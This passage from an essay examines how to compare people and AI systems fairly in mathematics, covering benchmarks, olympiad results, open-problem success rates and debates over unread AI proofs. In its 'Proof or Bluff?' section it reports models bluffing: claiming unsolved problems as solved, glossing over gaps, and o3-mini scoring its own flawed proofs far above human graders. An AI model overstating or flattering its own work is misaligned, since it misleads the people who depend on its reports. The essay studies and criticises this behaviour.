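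A claim that machines cannot do something is about competence, so a failed test supports it only if the test conditions did not cause the failure. Whether machines will outpace people is a question of performance, because an ability that never produces a proof adds nothing to mathematics. If people are slow, a comparison of performance should count that rather than correct for it.

Critics can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias that Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the scoring of machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, Shojaee and colleagues checked their models' Tower of Hanoi moves with a simulator that makes no mistakes, but a person writing out 255 moves would probably make mistakes.

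### Which people count as "human level"

Testing real people prevents this mistake, but many benchmark developers skip it. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

The baselines that exist are often weak. Wei and colleagues reviewed them in 2025. According to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, the review found three common faults:

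- Researchers tested few people, or whoever was easiest to recruit.
- People and models answered different sets of questions.
- Reports gave no estimate of uncertainty.

Suppose ten people average 70 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The true average for the group they represent could easily be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, so a model that scores 75 has not clearly beaten them. If the people also answered easier questions than the model did, even a model that scores 65 might be better than they are.

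The choice of people matters even more. Romero and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p).

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer has difficulty 3. If researchers test only olympiad contestants and half of them answer it, the same formula gives 0.3, although the question has not changed. Since nobody can test a sample of the whole world on every benchmark, Romero and colleagues use a language model to adjust the results of narrower groups for differences such as age and education. This puts benchmarks on a common scale but introduces the language model's errors.

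Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving them the same instructions and tools as the machine. This is sensible for measuring general intelligence but would be of little use for research mathematics, because most adults could not start on the problems and almost any current model would appear superhuman.

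The result of a comparison can change even when all the people are good at mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025 its developer, the research organization Epoch AI, invited about 40 specialists and outstanding undergraduates to a contest. They formed eight teams, which had internet access and four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved about 22 percent of them.

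| Compared with | Share of problems solved | Verdict on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The average team | About 19% | Above human level |
| The best team | About 26% | Slightly below human level |
| All eight teams together | About 35% | Well below human level |

The last row counts every problem that at least one team solved. It is the fairest row for judging what mathematicians can do as a group, while the team average is fairer for judging what one small group can do in an afternoon. All the human figures would probably have been higher if the teams had had more time.

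Models have improved greatly since then. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) reports that by January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31 percent of the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, where the previous best was 19 percent. Those scores predate the models that settled famous conjectures in the autumn. They also cannot be compared with the 2025 teams' results, because the teams worked on different problems.

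### "Proof or Bluff?"

IMO contestants, who are all under 20, have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. They have to write proofs, and Chen (2026) explains in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that this makes the contest harder than a test that judges only the final answer. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format.

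Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows the difference. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things from n. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ)/(n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive n. With n = 2 it becomes (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. So odd values of k fail, and we might guess that all even values work. The guess is right and would earn full marks on an answer-only test, but a proof has to show that even values work for every n, which takes far more effort.

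By early 2025, models were doing about as well as top students on answer-only competitions. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. They began within hours of the release of the 2025 USAMO problems, so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. They later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Each model tried every problem four times. All four judges had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges graded each solution independently, and in the original test they did not know which model had written it.

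| Model | Average score out of 42 | Cost of all 24 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | $6.23 |
| o3 | 9.1 | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | $2.21 |
| The other seven models | 0.9 to 2.0 | Up to $228.15 |

Of the models available before the problems came out, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 5 percent. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models earned full marks. The most expensive model, o1-pro, averaged 1.2 points.

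The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not. Their most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified step. Some dismissed essential steps as "trivial", and others checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Petrov and colleagues blamed some mistakes on training that rewards a boxed final answer. On Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then put only 2 in its box.

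This careful test of the models of spring 2025 showed that good scores on answer-only tests had exaggerated the models' ability, but it did not show a lasting limit. A year later GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 percent on the 2026 USAMO, or 40 points out of 42, as Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

Four months after the 2025 USAMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, just enough for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The newspaper Dawn reported the event as a human victory because five contestants had full marks. About a tenth of the contestants won gold, so the models scored near the top of the field but below the best contestants.

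Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that that year's problems were badly suited to measuring progress. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for an easy problem to 50 for a "brutal" one. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, but the new models had no opportunity to match that because no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50. Medals from different years are therefore hard to compare. Epoch AI considers reliability the real achievement, since each model could submit only one solution to each problem and all five solutions had no logical gaps.

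The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medalist, made a more general objection. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports his point that what AI can do depends on how we test it. Tao asked people to imagine changing the rules for the students. Their team leader might give them several days, let them use textbooks and the internet, have all six work on the same problem, or offer hints. The leader might also submit only the best of their solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good. Students who could not count on a bronze medal under the normal rules might then reliably win gold.

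AI systems had benefited from several of these changes. In 2024 Google's system took two to three days to solve four problems, which is longer than the exam allows. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that its 2025 model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. But OpenAI was not required to disclose how many copies of the model worked in parallel, and a thousand copies can do much more work than one student in the same time.

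In her Scientific American article, Emily Riehl compares this to letting several students work separately and then choose the best solution. The US team's 2026 marks, listed in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), show how pooling solutions might help people. One student scored 37, losing two points on Problem 5. A teammate scored only 26 but got full marks on that problem. If they had submitted the better of their two solutions to each problem, they would have scored 39. But the student who scored 26 would have gained nothing by pooling work with the teammate who scored 21, because that teammate did not do better on any problem.

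Models can use this method on a much larger scale. When the testing project MathArena ran publicly available models on the 2025 IMO, it sampled four answers to each problem. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, making 128 solutions per problem. The extra attempts help only if the model can recognize a correct solution. In "Proof or Bluff?", some AI graders were very poor at this. o3-mini's solutions averaged 0.9 points from the human judges and 19.5 when o3-mini graded them itself.

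In 2025, Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, said the organization could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from that summer, objected to claims that the solutions had been "officially graded", arguing that consulting a few individual graders is not the same as going through the IMO's full process. The post asked for public rules and an arbiter from outside the companies.

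### Perfect scores in 2026

The arrangements were better in 2026. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to respond within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu, one of the companies, said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both scored 42 out of 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants, or about 1 percent.

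| Year | System | Score at the IMO | Contestants with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, experimental models | 35 | 5 |
| 2026 | Celia and dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 7 |

Some of Tao's conditions matter much less now. Organizers set a time limit and did the grading, and anyone can repeat the experiment with a public model. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four systems and reported that all of them scored 42, so a selective announcement by one company can no longer explain the result. An enormous computing budget can't explain it either. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding-tool maker Cline, lists a price of $3.23 for a perfect score by GPT-5.6 Sol, so a hundred attempts would cost about $320.

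The number of attempts and how the answer is chosen from them still matter when comparing one system with another. Das reported 42 points for the model Kimi K3, but Cline's best score for it was 35. The problems were identical, so the seven-point gap, which is the value of a whole problem, must come from the set-up, the grading or chance.

Kimi K3's score in Cline's test also shows how imprecise "human level" is, even within a single competition. Its 35 points were far above the median contestant's 16 and would have won gold, since DeepSeek's 30 were enough. But seven students got full marks, and a US student who came ninth scored 39. Two members of the US team had perfect papers, so the team would also have beaten Kimi K3 if its members had been allowed to pool their solutions.

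A perfect score creates a new difficulty, because the IMO cannot distinguish a system that only just solves its problems from one that could solve much harder ones. The results show that the best systems equal the best contestants on problems of this kind, which people under 20 can solve in hours, but they don't measure performance on problems that take specialists years.

### Reworded problems and leaked answers

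A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the questions before. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for signs of this by changing the names and numbers in a popular set of school word problems while keeping the method of solution the same. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed.

They then added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such sentences reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent.

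Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. The experiment was good evidence that the models' scores on the original problems were unreliable. It was weaker evidence of a difference between models and people, who also fall for irrelevant details. To establish a difference, researchers would have to give both the original and the altered problems to both groups and compare how much their scores fell. The result is also two years old. Memorized answers cannot explain the perfect papers of 2026, because the problems were new.

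New problems are the best protection against leaked answers, but models released later may have trained on them. The May version of DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest score in "Proof or Bluff?", came out after the problems and solutions were public, so its score is weaker evidence than Gemini's. Keeping a benchmark private, as with FrontierMath, helps, but then outsiders cannot easily check the questions.

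Published work can contain much of the solution to a benchmark problem even when the problem itself is private. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model had found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. This would be cheating in a closed-book exam, but finding the right old paper is a valuable skill in research. The score is misleading only if readers assume the model worked without the literature. The headline's phrase "previously unsolved" is misleading because a benchmark problem already has a known answer.

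### Research problems with known answers

The First Proof project tries to get closer to research by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI said that people had chosen some of its answers to an early set as the best of a few attempts, and acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model solved six of the ten problems in a later set, whose results appeared in June 2026. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the number as "six or seven", which suggests that even experts can find it hard to decide whether a proof is basically right.

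"Humans outperform AI" was a fair summary if "humans" means the profession as a whole. Mathematicians had already solved every problem, so the human side started with ten out of ten. A single mathematician given ten questions from different fields would probably have solved fewer than six. The test also came before the AI proofs of that autumn.

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The whole set cost less than $150, while an expert would need perhaps several weeks to complete it.

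The graders had first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. Wrong answer keys are a serious problem when testing strong systems, because scores near the top of the scale then measure agreement with the experts as much as ability. If four of the 50 official answers are wrong, a solver that gets everything right scores 46, while one that makes the same four mistakes as the experts scores 50.

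When graders correct a test's answer key, they should recheck some of the answers they marked right as well as those they marked wrong, and regrade every model and person who took the test. If they recheck only the answers they marked wrong, the model's score can go up but never down, because they will not notice cases where the model and the key share a mistake.

When a benchmark question has no objective answer, the official answer may not reflect what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as humour, irony and morality. The participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7 percent of the time. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like ones, which also make similar mistakes. In mathematics, usually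 only human-level performance matters, because a proof can be valid even if no person would have written it.

### Comparing the choice of experiments

Most benchmarks test several abilities at once. A researcher who has a good idea but writes code slowly may lose to a machine with a worse idea. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had people and models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming speed could not decide the result.

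Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If the best human attempt needed 230 hours of computing to reach some result, the model would need about 100. This baseline is demanding because it uses the strongest human attempt instead of the average. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

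The design follows Firestone's advice to equalize a constraint that the test is not meant to measure. The model did the planning, which bears on the claim that machines can only carry out work that people have planned. But it chose experiments within a stated task, not the task itself, and results in AI research may not carry over to mathematics, where there is often no experiment to run.

The experts in TasteVal also had an AI agent working for them, so neither side worked without AI. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) think that evaluators should more often test people and AI working together, instead of only setting one against the other. They would still keep tests of AI on its own, which answer a different question. Their proposal fits mathematics well, since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. A study of such teams should also test the people and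 the AI separately to show what each contributes.

### What a fair comparison must report

Reporting standards from other fields cover much of what mathematics needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, recommends that developers report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about uncertainty and about how much the result depends on prompts and surrounding software.

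Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A report should therefore describe the tools that the people and the machines used. For a mathematics test, it should give at least the following details.

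| Condition | For the people | For the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Number, training and method of recruitment; individuals or teams | Exact model and version; number of copies working together |
| Questions | Which questions they answered, and in what form | Whether these were the same, and whether anyone translated them into Lean |
| Earlier exposure | Practice on similar problems | Whether questions or solutions were public before training ended or available during the test |
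| Time and cost | Hours allowed and payment | Hours, computing and money used, including failed attempts |
| Tools and help | Books, software, internet and colleagues | Software, internet, proof checkers and human guidance |
| Attempts | Number allowed, and who chose the submission | Number made, and who or what chose the submission |
| Grading | Who graded, and whether they knew the source | The same, plus any corrections to the answer key |
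| Uncertainty | Spread of scores, not just the average or the best | Spread across repeated runs and different prompts |
| Missing results | People who dropped out | Runs, models or companies that withdrew |

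## Comparing people and machines on open problems

Comparisons on open problems are even harder to control than competitions. People and machines start at different times and work on different problems, and failed attempts are rarely published, so the record of who solved what does not show which would do better under equal conditions.

### Head starts and hidden failures

People had 80 years to work on the unit distance problem between Erdős posing it in 1946 and OpenAI's model settling it in May 2026. But the model could draw on everything mathematicians had published in that time, including the towers of number fields that its proof needed. Nobody can repeat the comparison on this problem, because the conjecture is now known to be false.

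Alon and colleagues added personal comments to their paper on the disproof, and some of the comments mention earlier attempts at the problem. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample without finding one. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Without the AI's success, neither would have had much reason to say so in print. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem, so there are probably many more failed attempts that nobody has described.

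The record of AI's failures is incomplete too. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the disproof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

A selection effect also works against people. A problem is open only if everyone who tried it has failed, so people start with a score of zero on any list of open problems. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 problems and solve 900 of them, and a machine can solve 70 percent of those 900 and 70 percent of the other 100. The mathematicians lead by 900 to 700 on the whole list, but if we test the machine only on the 100 problems that are still open, it leads by 70 to 0.

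The First Proof project has the opposite bias, because mathematicians had already solved all of its problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the first ten had been open for years before their authors solved them. Those problems would not have been on the list if they were still unsolved.

### Bloom's four conditions

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, asked why people had missed the counterexample. He concluded that a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions:

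1. spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. expect to gain something by generalizing Erdős's grid to other number fields, and spend a long time exploring such constructions;
4. know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the towers, to see that existing results could finish the proof.

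As an illustration, if one mathematician in ten met each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. The true share could be smaller, because people who study points in the plane are rarely experts in class field theory.

Three of the conditions concern time, belief and persistence, and the fourth concerns knowledge. None requires reasoning too difficult for people. Bloom thinks the model met all four by combining "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. It also seems to have been less influenced by Erdős's opinion. Arul Shankar, who read the summary of the model's reasoning, found that the model spent a significant majority of its reasoning looking for a counterexample.

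### Attention or ability?

Wood believes the right experts could have found the counterexample, which suggests that people lacked attention rather than ability. She thinks the nine authors' expertise would have been enough a month earlier, if they had given the problem about as much time as they later spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a team, and the experts might not have agreed to work on the problem.

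Her judgement is plausible, but she made it after seeing the answer. Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against it, since he had the right expertise and looked for a counterexample without finding one, though he worked on it only briefly. He lists the choices the construction requires, such as how big the primes should be and how much they should split, and says it is intimidating even for someone who knows how it works. He suggests that AI may have an edge because it can explore such difficult territory for longer "without getting overwhelmed", which is partly a matter of ability.

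An experiment could test Wood's claim on another problem. The next time a company's model refutes a famous conjecture, the company could delay the announcement and tell a team of experts only that the conjecture is false. If the experts found a counterexample within a few weeks, they had mainly lacked a reason to look. If several such teams failed, it would be harder to attribute the machine's success to attention.

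According to Daniel Litt, a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI mathematics up to May came from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. Litt calls this "a vast expansion of the attention aimed at mathematical problems".

Litt also gives two reasons why a well-known problem might have a fairly short solution that everyone has missed. The people working on it may be committed to a wrong belief or a poor method, or the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know. People sometimes find such solutions too, and Litt's examples are Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. He thinks these cases have been rare, but expects AI to reveal quite a few more.

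Litt's own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few specialists that arguably every problem gets too little attention. Many of them also work on long research programmes instead of separate problems, and in May he thought AI had had little impact there. He did not expect that to last, and the October release included new results about elliptic curves, a central topic in arithmetic geometry.

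A shortage of attention is a good explanation of the unit distance result, but not of the proofs that followed in the autumn. People with the right expertise had already given the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture plenty of attention.

If a problem stayed open only because people never had time to look at it, a machine that solves it has still solved it first. The difference in available attention matters for whether machines outpace people, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model, but training a new expert in class field theory takes years.

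### What a success rate of 9.3 percent means

OpenAI's 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3 percent. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that each result is a set of related manuscripts and that the results were at different stages of verification. A stricter definition of success lowers the rate considerably.

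| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

The success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement by OpenAI implied a rate of 45 percent. For the ten results in August, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the rate 2 percent. The models improved during this period, so changes in the models can't explain why the rate fell from 45 percent to 9.3 percent in October. OpenAI could have raised the October rate to 37 percent, with the same model and the same proofs, by leaving out 3,000 of the problems on which it had no result to publish.

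Failed attempts also add to the computing time per result. OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result doesn't include them, and there were nearly 11 attempts for each result. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each result took about 32 hours in total.

Suppose that a specialist works on eight problems over ten years and solves four. This 50 percent success rate doesn't show that the specialist is five times as good as the model, because the specialist chose problems that looked solvable, could drop a hopeless one after a week without counting it, and spent more than a year on each of the eight. Someone who had to try all 4,000 problems, from every part of mathematics, and solved only four would have a rate of 0.1 percent. Comparing how many problems each solved isn't fair either, because the specialist may have cared about only those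 eight.

Besides the details of time, cost and tools that any fair test should report, a fair comparison would need:

- a list of problems chosen in advance by someone who is not competing;
- a record of every attempt by people and machines, including those they abandoned;
- the same starting date;
- an agreed definition of success, with partial results counted separately;
- an estimate of each problem's difficulty, made before anyone starts.

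Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI systems solve open problems. Bloom selected 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and an AI system has to prove or disprove their formal versions in Lean within a fixed budget. Nobody can improve a system's score by leaving out its failures. The sample is small, though, so if a system solved seven of the 68, its success rate on similar problems could easily be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent.

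The comparison still lacks results for people. Researchers could get them by paying specialists to work on a random selection of the same problems for a year and reporting every outcome. The selection effect would still remain, because all 68 are problems that people had already failed to solve. A list of new questions that neither people nor machines had tried would be better.

### Gowers's hint complexity

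Success rates mean little without some measure of how hard the problems are. Gowers describes one, hint complexity, that came out of discussions with three members of his research group at Cambridge, Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. They informally call it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Hint complexity is similarly based on the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof.

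To measure the length of a hint, Gowers imagines a hint book that translates strings of 0s and 1s into advice. The code is short for advice that is often useful and much longer for advice that hardly any proof needs. For example, 0 might mean "look for a counterexample" and 1 "look for a proof", so either hint would be one bit long.

An expert with no hints could still try every string in the book, and there are 2ᵏ strings of k bits. Gowers therefore suggests a score of

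2ᵏ + t,

where k is the total length of the hints and t is the time an expert needs to reconstruct the proof after receiving them. Here are two cases:

- k = 10 and t = 100 give 1,024 + 100 = 1,124.
- k = 20 and t = 10 give 1,048,576 + 10 = 1,048,586.

The 20-bit proof takes a tenth as long as the other once its hints are given, but its score is over 900 times higher because the hints are so much harder to guess. The two cases could also describe the same proof with different amounts of help. It would then make sense to use the lower score, since the ten extra bits save only 90 units of time.

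Gowers also corrects for surprise. Hardly anyone thought the unit distance conjecture was false, so the advice to look for a counterexample was worth more than one bit. He doesn't give a formula, but by the standard one in information theory, learning something you gave a probability of p is worth log₂(1/p) bits. If experts thought the chance of a counterexample was 1 in 32, the hint was worth five bits. The four extra bits would raise the score of the 10-bit case from 1,124 to 16,484.

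For the unit distance disproof, Gowers proposes hints along these lines:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalize the standard construction. This is another very common move, so its code would be short. An expert who thinks of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers will naturally try other number fields.
3. Use number fields of higher and higher degree, but keep the primes within a fixed limit. Will Sawin suggested this one. It is more specific, but number fields are already part of the picture by this stage, so it could still be fairly short.

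Sawin thought that an expert would probably need more help after that. Gowers still guessed that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, even with the correction for surprise, because much of what the proof needed was already in the literature. He thought the series would be quite a bit longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's related problem about the number of different distances between points, because that proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He called all this wild speculation.

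The measure replaces a vague question with the clearer one of whether people can still find proofs with a higher hint complexity than AI can. In May, Gowers thought that AI's wide knowledge of the literature and capacity to pursue unlikely ideas might give it an advantage, but only where the complexity is fairly low. He added that proofs with long hints are very hard for people to find too.

Nobody can calculate such scores yet, because nobody has written the hint book. Two reasonable books might differ by ten bits on the same proof, which would change 2ᵏ by a factor of 1,024. The score also depends on the expert, since a number theorist would need fewer hints for the unit distance disproof than a geometer. It depends on the date too, because an expert who has read the published proof needs no hints. Any series of hints gives only an upper limit on the score, since someone may later find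 a shorter one.

The formula adds a number of strings to an amount of time, so the score depends on the unit of time. If t is 100 hours, measuring it in minutes raises the first score from 1,124 to 7,024. Gowers acknowledges that the formula also ignores the time needed to explore the possible hints. If testing each string took as long as reconstructing the proof, the total time would be 2ᵏ × t, or 102,400 hours in the first case and 10,485,760 hours in the second. The 20-bit proof would then be only about 100 times as hard as the other.

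Someone has to understand a proof before they can write hints for it. Nobody can yet write them for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody has read the whole proof.

### Does a proof count if nobody has read it?

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, a set of recommendations from September 2026 that draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, explains why unread proofs are a problem for the profession. By custom, mathematicians understand the arguments in their papers, have checked them themselves and take full responsibility for them. They also give talks and answer questions about important results. With AI, a person can now obtain a proof without being able to do any of this. The document also recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

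The recommendations came from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. When OpenAI released its results the following week, The Express Tribune quoted the group as calling this "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg make a stronger objection in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. They argue that a proof written by a language model cannot give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes.

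1. A model learns from a finite number of examples, and these always fit more than one rule.
2. The model may therefore have learned a concept that differs from ours in some case nobody has tested.
3. Its past reliability makes its next proof probably correct, but a high probability is not mathematical justification.
4. Human checking does not solve this, because checking a model's proof is harder than checking a person's.
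5. Having a model translate the proof into a formal language does not solve it either, because the translation may be wrong.

Their example of a deviant concept is "quus", from the philosopher Saul Kripke. It gives the same answers as "plus" until the total exceeds some enormous number that nobody has yet reached, so every sum we have checked fits both rules. A model could even have learned a version of addition that works everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof.

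People also learn from a finite number of examples, but Tanswell and Berg argue that this doubt applies less to them because they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely form different concepts of this kind. Models are more like an alien intelligence, and already make mistakes that no mathematician would. This is a fair reason to trust an unchecked proof by a model less than one by a colleague.

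They compare relying on a model to the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random choices to test whether a number is prime. A composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is below 1 in 10³⁰. Fifty rounds are far more reliable than an ordinary published proof, but mathematicians do not accept them as a proof that the number is prime, so reliability alone does not make something a proof.

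Tanswell and Berg use the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine makes the decisions and a person watches for errors. Referees know where people tend to go wrong, but a model can make an error anywhere, even in a routine passage, and its fluent style hides the error. As errors become rarer, readers also find it harder to keep looking for them. This is a concern for the roughly 216 results in the October release that lacked a complete Lean proof.

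The argument does not work against a formal proof of a statement that people have already checked. Tanswell and Berg are right that a model could mistranslate a theorem and get a certificate for a different statement. But nobody had to rely on a model's translation of the Riemann hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Lean also interprets every symbol by its definition, whatever the model has learned. If the model had added incorrectly on line 1,389, Lean would have rejected that line. The remaining doubts, about faults in the checkers or the hardware, apply equally to formal proofs written by people.

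Philosophers had a similar dispute about the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976 that needed a computer to check a huge number of cases. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof, only the result of an experiment with a computer. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that someone has calculated correctly. Most mathematicians accepted the theorem, and Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof.

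### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Many mathematicians objected to the Four Colour proof mainly because it did not help them understand the theorem. A June 2026 essay in Boston Review quotes Frank Bonsall, who regarded personal understanding as the essential element of a proof, and Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof "makes us wiser". The essay describes many mathematicians' nightmare as an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to a million lines of code and marks the defeat of human understanding. The actual proof of the hypothesis, which appeared five months later, was 17 million lines long.

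Someone can make this complaint and still accept that the theorem is true. Gowers's "no-coincidence principle" is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. A Lean certificate can establish that the primes are distributed as evenly as Riemann thought without showing anyone why.

Mathematicians can understand a proof before they are certain it is correct, or become certain first. In 1998, Thomas Hales finished a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the most efficient way to pack equal spheres. The referees gave up after years of trying to verify the whole argument. Hales started a project to formalize it in 2003 and completed it 11 years later, so he waited 16 years for certainty about a proof whose ideas he had understood from the start. The Riemann hypothesis result was certified in a day, but mathematicians may need years to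 understand it.

Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that understanding is also valuable because the limits of the human mind drive mathematicians to invent concepts. People can hold only a few things in mind at once and find long calculations tedious. John Napier, for example, complained that long multiplications and divisions were tedious, and invented logarithms to replace them with additions and subtractions.

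Grouping ideas under broader ones also saves effort. Searching a million separate ideas could mean considering every one. If we sort them into groups of ten, sort those groups into larger groups of ten, and so on, we get six levels with ten choices at each, so a search has to consider at most 60 choices.

In Aenugu's model, inventing a concept is worthwhile if finding it and then using it to solve the problem takes less effort than continuing without it. Suppose a proof by existing methods would take a person 1,000 hours, while a new concept would take 300 hours to find and reduce the remaining work to 200. Looking for the concept would save the person 500 hours. It would save much less time for a machine that can do the 1,000 hours of work overnight. This could help explain why the Riemann proof is so long.

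The evidence for this theory consists mostly of historical episodes that fit it, and Aenugu leaves open whether language models can create new abstractions. The theory also doesn't imply a limit to what AI can achieve. Machines face constraints too, because computing costs money, and Aenugu suggests making those constraints more like people's so that machines discover more useful concepts.

Runge proposes nearly the opposite, which is to use a machine to measure mathematical progress. A shared public AI system would replace papers as the main measure of what someone has contributed, though papers would still help people understand mathematics. The system's "horizon" is the set of theorems it can prove with at least a given probability, within a fixed computing budget, when those theorems have been removed from its knowledge.

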